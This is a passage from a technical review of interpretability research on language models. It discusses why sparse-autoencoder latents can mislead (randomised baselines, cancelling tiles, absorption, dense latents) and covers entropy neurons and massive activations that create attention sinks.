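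Correcting for the number of tests would have saved the salmon study, but it would not help with Heap and colleagues' latents, whose descriptions really do predict activity. What they need is a better comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

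With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so a modest number of copies can be enough. The paper tries this on BERT with simple classifiers that predict a film review's sentiment from the model's activations. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than chance, but the test could not distinguish them from classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. In a similar test on parts of speech, the trained model did better than the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the words themselves.

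A more fundamental problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, in which case no correction or comparison will identify the right one. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. A dictionary that divides the same activations differently on each run seems to be an example of this problem.

#### Dictionaries that barely learn

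*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the dictionary but not the model. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In a third, the encoder weights were fixed. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

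The comparison is less damning for the version whose directions could move. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, so training may have improved it a good deal. The team's test on artificial data avoids this difficulty because the team knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, into 100 dimensions. Three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the true features.

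### How cancelling latents come to look important

Even when removing a latent makes a model much worse, the latent may be arbitrary rather than something the model was using. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested ten language models and found that in most of them, the latents with the largest ablation effects were the least likely to recur.

They trained several TopK dictionaries on the middle layer of each model, allowing 64 active latents per token. They then set each latent to zero in the reconstruction, ran the model on the result, and ranked the latents by how much the cross-entropy loss rose. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 latents chosen at random.

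Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, the extreme values that help draw attention to certain tokens. These values are so large that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). This direction is well defined, and every dictionary has to reconstruct it accurately to get a low error, but a dictionary can do so in many ways.

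Take a space of three dimensions with PC1 along the first axis, and an activation of $(28, 0, 0)$. One latent with direction $(1, 0, 0)$ at strength 28 would reconstruct it exactly. So would two latents that each point mostly elsewhere:

$$50\,(0.28,\ 0.96,\ 0) + 50\,(0.28,\ -0.96,\ 0) = (28,\ 0,\ 0)$$

Their components along the second axis, 48 and −48, cancel. TopK limits how many latents are active but does not penalize how strongly they activate, so when there are spare slots it does not favor the single latent over the pair. Another run could equally use $(0.28,\ 0,\ 0.96)$ and $(0.28,\ 0,\ -0.96)$, which cancel along the third axis. The similarity between a latent in the first pair and one in the second is $0.28^2 \approx 0.08$, so neither would count as recurring.

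Setting one latent of the first pair to zero upsets the cancellation:

| Latents set to zero | Reconstruction | Squared error | Share outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(28, 0, 0)$ | 0 | – |
| One | $(14, \pm 48, 0)$ | 2,500 | 92% |
| Both | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 784 | 0% |

Removing one latent causes over three times the squared error of removing both. Most of that error is a value of 48 along an axis where the model's own activation was zero. The arithmetic resembles that of the noise-carrying unit B above, but unit B was part of the network, and the two opposing 48s here exist only in the dictionary.

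The real dictionaries each contained 38 to 106 latents of this kind, about 1% of the latents in use. Delisle and Tan call them tiles because together they cover PC1. At most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. Latents that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run that had any, but five of the ten dictionaries had none.

#### Testing the explanation

Delisle and Tan tested whether the damage from ablating a tile comes from losing part of PC1, which the model needs. For each of the top 50 latents, they removed only the part of its contribution that lay outside PC1. In GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. In the other models they tested, the figure ranged from 71% to 107%.

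This rules out the loss of PC1 as the main cause in those four models, but it doesn't by itself establish cancellation. An ordinary latent has hardly any component along PC1, so removing everything except that component would also reproduce nearly all of the latent's effect. This happened in the two Gemma models, which scored 106–107% even though most of their top 50 latents did recur.

Stronger evidence comes from removing latents together. If tiles cancel outside PC1, removing the outside parts of many at once should do less harm than the separate removals add up to, while removing the PC1 parts of many at once should do more. Both happened with the top 50 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B:

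| Part removed | One latent at a time, effects added up (nats) | All 50 together (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Outside PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |
| Whole latent | 5.50 | 5.65 |

Delisle and Tan also measured the cancellation directly. For a group of latents chosen for being unusually well aligned with PC1, they added up the squared sizes of the outside parts and divided by the squared size of the sum of those parts. This ratio would be about 1 if the latents neither cancelled nor reinforced each other, and it was 0.89–0.99 for random groups. For the groups aligned with PC1, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

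Another check was to penalise large strengths. In the example, the cancelling pair needs a total strength of 100 and the single aligned latent needs 28, so a penalty on total strength should favour the single latent. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 dictionaries raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed reconstruction and sparsity by less than 1%. The model was the same throughout, so the dictionaries' training objective had determined which latents looked important. Most of the new top 50 were still partly aligned with PC1, so the penalty made the top latents more consistent across runs but did not concentrate PC1 in one latent.

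#### Removing PC1 from the dictionary's job

As a fix, Delisle and Tan propose subtracting PC1 from the activations before training the dictionary and adding it back to the reconstruction before the model uses it. The model still receives PC1, but the dictionary no longer has to rebuild it. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking worked about as well, and 77.5–96% of the remaining top 50 recurred.

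The new top latents had much smaller effects. In GPT-2, removing one raised the loss by about 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.097 for one of the old top 50. They were more useful for steering, though. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each ranking and changed their activations to try to switch a model between "is" and "are", without the switch also happening when they changed an irrelevant noun. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% to 32% with the corrected ranking and to 37.5% with the retrained dictionary. The gains in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B were below ten percentage points.

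The problem affected only some models and layers, but it occurred with more than one kind of ablation. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 explained 70% and 78% of the variance, about 90% of the top 50 recurred without any fix. The same was true of the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explained only 11%. Replacing a latent's activation with its average gave results as bad as zeroing it. But when Delisle and Tan replaced it with another of its nonzero values, only on tokens where the latent was active, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2 and 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

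A large ablation effect therefore shows only that the model performs badly when the latent is missing from the reconstruction. This can happen because the rest of the reconstruction was built to cancel that latent, so the effect does not show that the model has the feature. The evidence for the Arabic-script latent is harder to explain away because the harm fell on the tokens that the latent's description predicted. A researcher who has only a ranking by effect size should at least check whether the top latents recur and how closely they align with PC1.

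Massive activations don't explain most of the disagreement between runs. With PC1 removed, between 44% and 68% of all latents still recurred, about the same share as before.

### The same region, divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend the latents that don't recur. The individual latents change from run to run, but they point into much the same part of the space each time. Two people can draw different pairs of perpendicular axes on a flat sheet of paper and still agree about where the sheet is. Similarly, two dictionaries could represent the same subspace (a set of directions that includes every combination of its members) with different latents.

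They tested whether this could happen using artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained on the data found the 80 nearly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the dictionaries recovered the plane itself reasonably well. In GPT-2, the directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one run summarised those of other runs almost as well.

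This is weaker evidence when the subspace is large. The unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap a great deal by chance. Delisle and Tan explicitly compared the overlap for their own PC1-aligned latents with chance, on a scale where 1 means the smaller subspace lies wholly inside the larger.

| Model | Overlap between runs | Expected by chance |
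|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The overlap was above chance in every model, which supports the idea that something in the model constrains where these latents go. But the overlap was far from complete, and in GPT-2 it was only slightly above chance.

Most unstable latents have little effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage. Descriptions of unstable latents tended to be about spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while descriptions of stable ones more often involved phrases or meaning. The removal result is compatible with Delisle and Tan's, because a few dozen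 tiles with very large effects can top a ranking without much changing the average for unstable latents.

Recurrence across runs distinguished a trained model from a random one better than automatic descriptions did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random version of GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many descriptions still scored well. On this evidence, a latent that recurs probably reflects something in the model's activations. One that doesn't recur may still lie in a region the model uses, but its exact direction and any description that depends on it are specific to one run of the dictionary.

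### Latents that split and absorb features

Some artefacts should recur in every retrained dictionary, because the training objective rewards them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied two of them in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words as a test case.

Splitting occurs when a dictionary has several latents for what could be one feature. One dictionary had separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a small l. This is fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to describe and a researcher can combine them.

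Absorption is more misleading. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Another latent, active on variants of "short", represented the first letter of that word instead. This happens because the dictionary is trained to be sparse. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same sum at strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, with one active latent instead of two. Since "short" always starts with S, the dictionary can use the single latent every time the word appears. In a toy model with four features, the dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only alongside another.

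When the model had to give the first letter of "short", removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect, and removing the "starts with S" latent had none because it wasn't active. Chanin and colleagues then took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" latent before removing what was left, and the effect disappeared. The model was using a first-letter feature, as one would expect, but the dictionary had included it in the "short" latent, so the first results are misleading if the latents are taken at face value.

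They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Absorption can give a latent with an apparently simple description, such as "words beginning with S", exceptions that look arbitrary, such as "short", when the feature in the model has no such exceptions.

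## Features that are active on much of the text

Absorption makes a feature that the model uses look more irregular than it is. By contrast, dense latents, which are active on more than about 10% of tokens, look like a fault of the dictionary but may reflect something in the model.

Dense latents, which are active on at least a tenth of tokens, are a small part of any dictionary. Sun and colleagues mostly studied dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and their figures imply that only about 105 latents in the last layer's dictionary were dense. But because each one is active so often, the average token activates ten or more of them. Anyone who uses the dictionary to analyze a sentence will therefore often encounter latents that are hard to describe.

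### Training dense latents away

The usual training objective does nothing to discourage dense latents in particular. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, explained why in 2025 and proposed a remedy. They worked with JumpReLU dictionaries, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it. The standard penalty counts the latents active on each token. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the average penalty is

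$$\lambda \sum_i p_i$$

One latent that is active on 40% of tokens therefore costs the same as four latents that are each active on 10%. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is now 2.0 for the single latent and 0.8 in total for the four rarer ones. For a latent that is active on 1% of tokens, the penalty is only 10% higher than before.

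Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The new penalty removed most of the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution largely unchanged. Reconstruction became slightly worse for the same average number of active latents.

They also argued that the usual way of averaging description scores hides the problem. A dictionary might have 1,000 readable latents, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 10 unreadable ones, each active on half of tokens. About 99% of its latents would be readable, but an average token would activate one readable latent and five unreadable ones. When they weighted each latent's score by how often it was active, dictionaries with the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones. Descriptions were generally worse for more frequent latents, although some frequent latents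 were easy to describe.

The arithmetic also shows how the penalty could go wrong. If an uninterpretable quantity in the model matters on 40% of tokens, the dictionary can lower its penalty by dividing that quantity among four equally uninterpretable latents. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility, calling it "sweeping the problem under the rug", and were unsure whether dense latents should be removed at all. In the comments on their post, one reader objected that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses all the time. Splitting them up could then improve the description scores while making the dictionary represent the model less accurately. The team agreed that this was plausible and said they had offered the penalty as a proof of concept.

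Frequency penalties have since become more widely used. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that a later collection of open dictionaries used a frequency penalty, which prevented dense latents from forming. Researchers who rely on that collection will see few or no dense latents, even if the models themselves have dense features.

At least one researcher has worked on both sides of this dispute. Senthooran Rajamanoharan helped design the penalty, and he also co-wrote the paper in which Sun and colleagues describe such penalties as ad hoc and argue that dense latents are features.

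### Deleting the subspace and training again

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model's activations. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, the model's last layer, and picked out the dense latents.
2. They deleted the subspace that these latents span, by setting every activation to zero along all of its directions.
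3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. For comparison, they repeated steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of sparse latents.

With the dense subspace deleted, the new SAE had almost no dense latents. Deleting the subspace of the sparse latents had no such effect. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

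If the training procedure tended to produce dense latents from any activations, it should have produced new ones from the activations that remained. It did not, which is evidence against the idea that dense latents are just a sign of poor optimisation.

Deleting the sparse latents probably removed more dimensions than deleting the dense ones, yet dense latents still formed. In that respect, the comparison is stricter than it looks. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens came in opposite pairs, and each pair spans only one dimension. A hundred dense latents might therefore span little more than fifty dimensions, while a hundred sparse ones would span close to a hundred.

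The comparison also doesn't control for variance. Many dense latents lie in directions where activations are large, so deleting those directions probably removed much more of the variance than the control deletion did. A control matched for variance would show whether large variance alone is enough to produce dense latents.

Even with a perfect control, the experiment would show only that the density comes from the activations, not that the model uses the subspace. Suppose some quantity varies evenly between −1 and 1 along a direction $v$, on every token. A dictionary will represent it with two opposite latents, each active on about half the tokens. If someone deletes $v$ from the activations and retrains the dictionary, both latents will disappear, whether or not any later part of the model uses $v$.

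It also doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to one dense feature. Suppose 20 unrelated features, each active on 2% of tokens, overlap enough for a single latent to respond to all of them. That latent would be active on $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$ of tokens, and deleting its direction would remove it just as effectively. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such noisy blends, but they cannot yet distinguish these from truly dense features.

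### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort dense latents into six classes and find out what they do. They changed the model's activations and observed the result for only two of the classes.

| Class | Test for membership | Intervention on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Activity tracks the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text (rank correlation beyond ±0.4) | No |
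| Context-binding | Steering changes the topic of the model's writing in the intended direction in over 75% of changes | Yes |
| Null space | More than 0.2 of the latent's encoder weight lies in the ten directions that the output matrix reads least | Yes |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter | No |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent is active (a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) | No |
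| PC1 | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 | No |

It makes sense for position latents to be dense, because a model always needs to track roughly how far it is into a sentence, for example to predict a full stop. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs were common before layer 10. When the researchers added line breaks that were only formatting, a paragraph latent did not respond to them, so it seems to follow actual paragraphs. This is good evidence that the model contains information about position. Removing the latent's direction and checking whether predictions of full stops get worse would directly test whether the model uses that information.

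The evidence for the meaningful-word class is weaker. These latents are mostly in early layers. Many of them scored around 0.8 on about 10,000 sentences with grammatical labels, but the researchers arrived at this grouping after narrower categories had predicted the latents less well. Trying several groupings makes it easier to find a match by chance.

Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the next token. The last layer had 114 of them, and 21 of these were dense, making up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose scores it affected most began with R. A reader who looked only at the tokens where it was active might see no pattern, because the pattern is in the possible next tokens. The researchers didn't intervene on these latents, but only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after this layer, so the matrix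 shows fairly directly how a change along a latent's direction would affect each token's score.

The test identifies the PC1 direction but not its purpose. In many layers, a pair of opposite latents reconstructed most of PC1, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not remove the pair or add many more. The pair was hard to interpret from its activity.

The six classes leave more than half of the dense latents unexplained. They also come almost entirely from one model, with one dictionary size and sparsity setting for each layer.

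### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active through long stretches of text, and what they seem to represent depends on the text. In one article, a latent from layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another article, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference. A language model gave specific descriptions of the first latent when it saw examples from a single text, such as references to the band Greta Van Fleet, but vague ones when the examples came from several texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

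Sun and colleagues propose that such a pair works as a register, a place where the model keeps track of which of the current text's topics is active. They tested this by steering:

1. Gemma-2-2B read at least 400 tokens of a web text. The researchers collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair had been active for at least five tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the text normally, and then again while the researchers pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. They first removed whatever lay along the pair's line, and then added the chosen latent at twice its earlier strength in that text.
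3. A second language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases or the second's, or whether this was unclear.

The researchers then counted how often steering changed the verdict, and what share of those changes were in the intended direction. That share would be about half if steering changed the topic at random, but it was 81.5% for one pair in layer 13.

They also repeated the judging with example phrases from other texts. Across the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge called 2.4–5.1% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. We would expect this if the latents had no constant meaning across texts.

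However, some of this difference would appear whatever the latent does, because a continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other phrases from that article more than phrases from an unrelated one. The changes in the intended direction are better evidence, though they come from pairs chosen for high scores. Pushing at twice the earlier strength may also put the model into a state it wouldn't normally reach. Pushing along random lines with the same strength would be a useful control. Sun and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the latents represent an abstract property that is the same everywhere but hard to put into words.

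If the register hypothesis is right, each of these latents has a short description within any one text, but that description changes from text to text. Standard scoring methods require one description that works across all texts, so they would rate these latents as uninterpretable.

### How a model changes its confidence

The null-space latents, which made up 40% of the dense latents in the last layer, looked most like noise. Their activity was hard to interpret, and the tokens they promoted were mostly fragments that rarely appeared in the training data. By definition, these latents lie largely in directions to which the output matrix gives little weight, so the model would seem not to use them.

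The explanation came from earlier work on neurons. Researchers had noticed that the last layer of GPT-2 contains a few neurons with very large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Weight decay shrinks weights that do nothing, so the large weights suggested that these neurons had a use. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how these "entropy neurons" work.

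The mechanism depends on normalisation, a step just before the output matrix that rescales the residual stream. In GPT-2 this step is LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average of the numbers in $x$, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The full version also has learned scales and offsets. Gemma and Llama models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. Both versions give every vector about the same size, so adding something large in one direction makes the rest of the vector smaller.

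In a simplified version, the vector has three numbers. Normalisation divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by 10. The output matrix uses the first number as the score for token A and the second as the score for token B, and does not use the third. A neuron adds 12 to the third number.

| | Vector | Divisor | Scores for A and B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron off | $(4, 3, 0)$ | 5 | 8.0 and 6.0 | 0.88 |
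| Neuron on | $(4, 3, 12)$ | 13 | 3.1 and 2.3 | 0.68 |
| Neuron on, divisor held at 5 | $(4, 3, 12)$ | 5 | 8.0 and 6.0 | 0.88 |

The neuron makes the model less confident but leaves A as the most likely token, even though the output matrix maps the neuron's output to zero. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. In the example, it rises from 0.37 to 0.62.

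Lowering the model's confidence in A can reduce its average loss. If A is correct, the neuron raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.38, but if B is correct, it lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.15. So the neuron reduces the average loss if B is correct more than about 21% of the time.

#### Evidence from GPT-2 and other models

The output matrix of GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in that 768-dimensional space that barely affect the scores, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Together the directions are called an effective null space, since in a true null space the effect would be exactly zero.

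They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its divisor held constant, as in the last row of the table above. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons, some of which lost most of their effect. Entropy neurons also appeared in other model families, including Pythia and LLaMA 2 7B.

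A common method called direct logit attribution would have missed most of what these neurons do, because it estimates a neuron's effect by multiplying its output by the output matrix while holding the divisor fixed.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small works as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right, but lowers it by much more when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

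The neuron also responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activity at its average level from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activity depends on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Disabling one of these heads made the neuron much less active. The neuron seems to limit the model's confidence when the model is copying.

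These experiments show that the model uses entropy neurons in normal operation, but they don't fully show that the neurons help on average, because the main measurements recorded only the size of each change in loss, not whether the loss rose or fell.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence by moving the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data, which are a sensible guess when the model has little other information. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. The model tends to predict these tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the real frequencies. Each of these neurons changes the scores of a huge number of tokens, so a list of the words it promotes would reveal little about its purpose.

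#### The same mechanism in dense latents

Sun and colleagues tested whether null-space latents in Gemma-2-2B also affect the entropy of the model's predictions. They removed the variation along each latent's direction and measured the change in entropy, with 50 random latents for comparison. Some null-space latents had much larger effects than the random ones. The activity of one pair closely tracked the entropy, and removing that pair lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the RMSNorm divisor constant.

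This is the best evidence that an opaque dense latent has a function, because the researchers predicted the effect from the latent's geometry and also tested how the latent produces it. But other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unknown. Sun and colleagues speculate that one possibility is that they carry the signal for attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever their content.

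#### Removing normalisation

If entropy neurons act only by changing the divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the changing divisor in each normalisation step with a fixed average. They did this one step at a time, fine-tuning the model in between, because removing all the steps at once had broken it.

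They then replaced the activations of three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the loss for all three neurons in the original model but had no effect on the loss in the model without LayerNorm.

The mathematics almost guarantees this result for a neuron that writes only to the null space, but the experiment also tests whether these neurons affected the output in another way. Apparently they had no other important effect. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact, and the neurons' effect shrank considerably but didn't disappear. So fine-tuning alone explains part of the drop, but not all of it.

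The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large to be caused by the entropy neurons alone.

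Even so, the model's loss on held-out web text was only 0.025 nats higher than the control's. So GPT-2 uses its entropy neurons, but a network can predict text almost as well without them. It is less clear whether it could predict text equally well, because the gap stayed about the same when the researchers fine-tuned for longer. Normalisation may provide a small benefit that the model can't fully replace, and regulating confidence could be part of that benefit.

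### A real subspace with arbitrary axes

The retraining experiment tested the subspace that all the dense latents span together, so its evidence that the subspace is real doesn't automatically apply to the individual latents that the six classes describe. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper with nearly the same title and retraining result, reports that dictionaries trained from different random starts learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents.

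There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a model tracks its position in the sentence along a direction $u$ and its position in the paragraph along a perpendicular direction $w$, with strengths $a$ and $b$. The same activation can be written in two ways:

$$a\,u + b\,w = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{u+w}{\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{u-w}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

If both quantities are present on nearly every token, either version needs two active latents, so a penalty on the number of active latents does not favor the model's own directions. The penalty does distinguish the two versions when features are sparse, because when only $u$ is present, the left-hand version needs one latent and the right-hand version still needs two. Sparsity therefore helps recover the right directions for features that usually occur alone, but helps little with features that are nearly always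 present.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may span the model's dense features without aligning with them. They saw signs of this in the position class, where latents that tracked full stops also tended to track line breaks. Each of these latents could be a mixture of two features, but full stops and line breaks also tend to occur together in text.

Delisle and Tan's later study of PC1 found that different latents can reconstruct this single, well-defined direction in each training run. Gemma-2-2B was a partial exception, with two latents that pointed mostly along PC1 and recurred in every run. The study's cutoff for these latents was close to the one Sun and colleagues used, so the PC1 pair that Sun and colleagues found in the same model is probably stable too. In GPT-2 or Qwen-2.5-7B, a researcher who studied a latent that partly reconstructs PC1 could easily be describing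 one that arose by chance in a single training run.

However, many of the latents Delisle and Tan studied may not be dense. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were active almost only on the first token. The unstable latents Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 were also active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, so density is only one reason a latent's direction might be arbitrary.

The evidence for the subspace as a whole is stronger. Sun and colleagues compared the dense subspaces of dictionaries for different layers of Gemma-2-2B. The subspaces for layers 10 to 22 largely overlapped, while subspaces spanned by random sparse latents were almost perpendicular from layer to layer. Since each layer had its own dictionary, the overlap is unlikely to be an accident of training. It suggests that the middle layers share a fixed set of directions for information they carry on most tokens.

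A description such as "position in the paragraph" might fit a latent whose direction appears in only one dictionary, and removing that latent would then remove parts of several features. Researchers would learn more by removing the whole dense subspace from the running model and comparing the rise in loss with the rise from removing other subspaces that hold as much variance.

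## Massive activations

Researchers have run many experiments that remove massive activations, the extreme values found at a few tokens. In some models, setting just two of these values to zero reduces performance to the level of guessing.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. When LLaMA2-7B processed a short sentence, at most four of the 40,000 or so activations in a layer were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depended on the text. Across 100 long texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

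*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of 24 recent open models still have massive activations. The largest values ranged from about 120 in a small Qwen3.5 model to almost 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B.

### From a spike to an attention sink

The fullest account of how these values arise and what they do comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They found that one or two early blocks produce the extreme values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and MLP blocks, it is the fourth block, an MLP. As in Qwen3-32B, each neuron's activation is a product of two numbers. For the neurons that create the spike, both numbers measure nearly the same direction $s$, so their product is roughly a square:

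$$\text{spike} \approx g\,(s \cdot h)^2 = g\,d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $h$ is the token's normalised vector, which has $d$ numbers and length $\sqrt d$. The angle between $h$ and $s$ is $\theta$, and $g$ is a large constant set by the weights. In Llama 2 7B, $d = 4{,}096$, so a token with a cosine of 0.5 to $s$ gets a spike of $1{,}024g$, while a token in an unrelated direction, with a typical cosine of $1/64$, gets only $g$. All the spiking coordinates respond to almost the same direction, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.

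The first token lines up with $s$ because of its position. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, and each attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever the text. Between 98% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

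The spike then persists in the residual stream because the middle blocks typically add values to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike.

Normalisation before each block then makes tokens with spikes look almost identical, through the same shrinking effect that entropy neurons rely on. Take two vectors of four numbers whose last two coordinates hold the information specific to each token:

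| | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (2000, −1500, 3, 1) | (1.6, −1.2, 0.002, 0.001) |
| Token 2 | (1600, −1200, −2, 4) | (1.6, −1.2, −0.002, 0.004) |

Normalisation has shrunk the token-specific part almost to nothing, and both tokens now present the same fixed vector to the next block.

Attention heads make use of this fixed vector. A head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each token so far, and gives each token a score $s_j$. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

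$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something, even when no earlier token is relevant. A key that is the same in every text gives the head a default place to put its attention. If nine ordinary tokens score 0 and the first token scores 6, the first token gets 98% of the attention. If the first token also scored 0, each token would get 10%, and the head would write an average of all ten into the stream.

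Tokens that attract attention in this way are called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A head reads nearly the same thing from a sink for every token, which works like adding a constant to the head's output.

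One or a few blocks near the end of the network write values about the same size as the spike but opposite in sign, so the spike is almost gone before the model predicts the next token. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in block 62.

### Removing the values from a trained model

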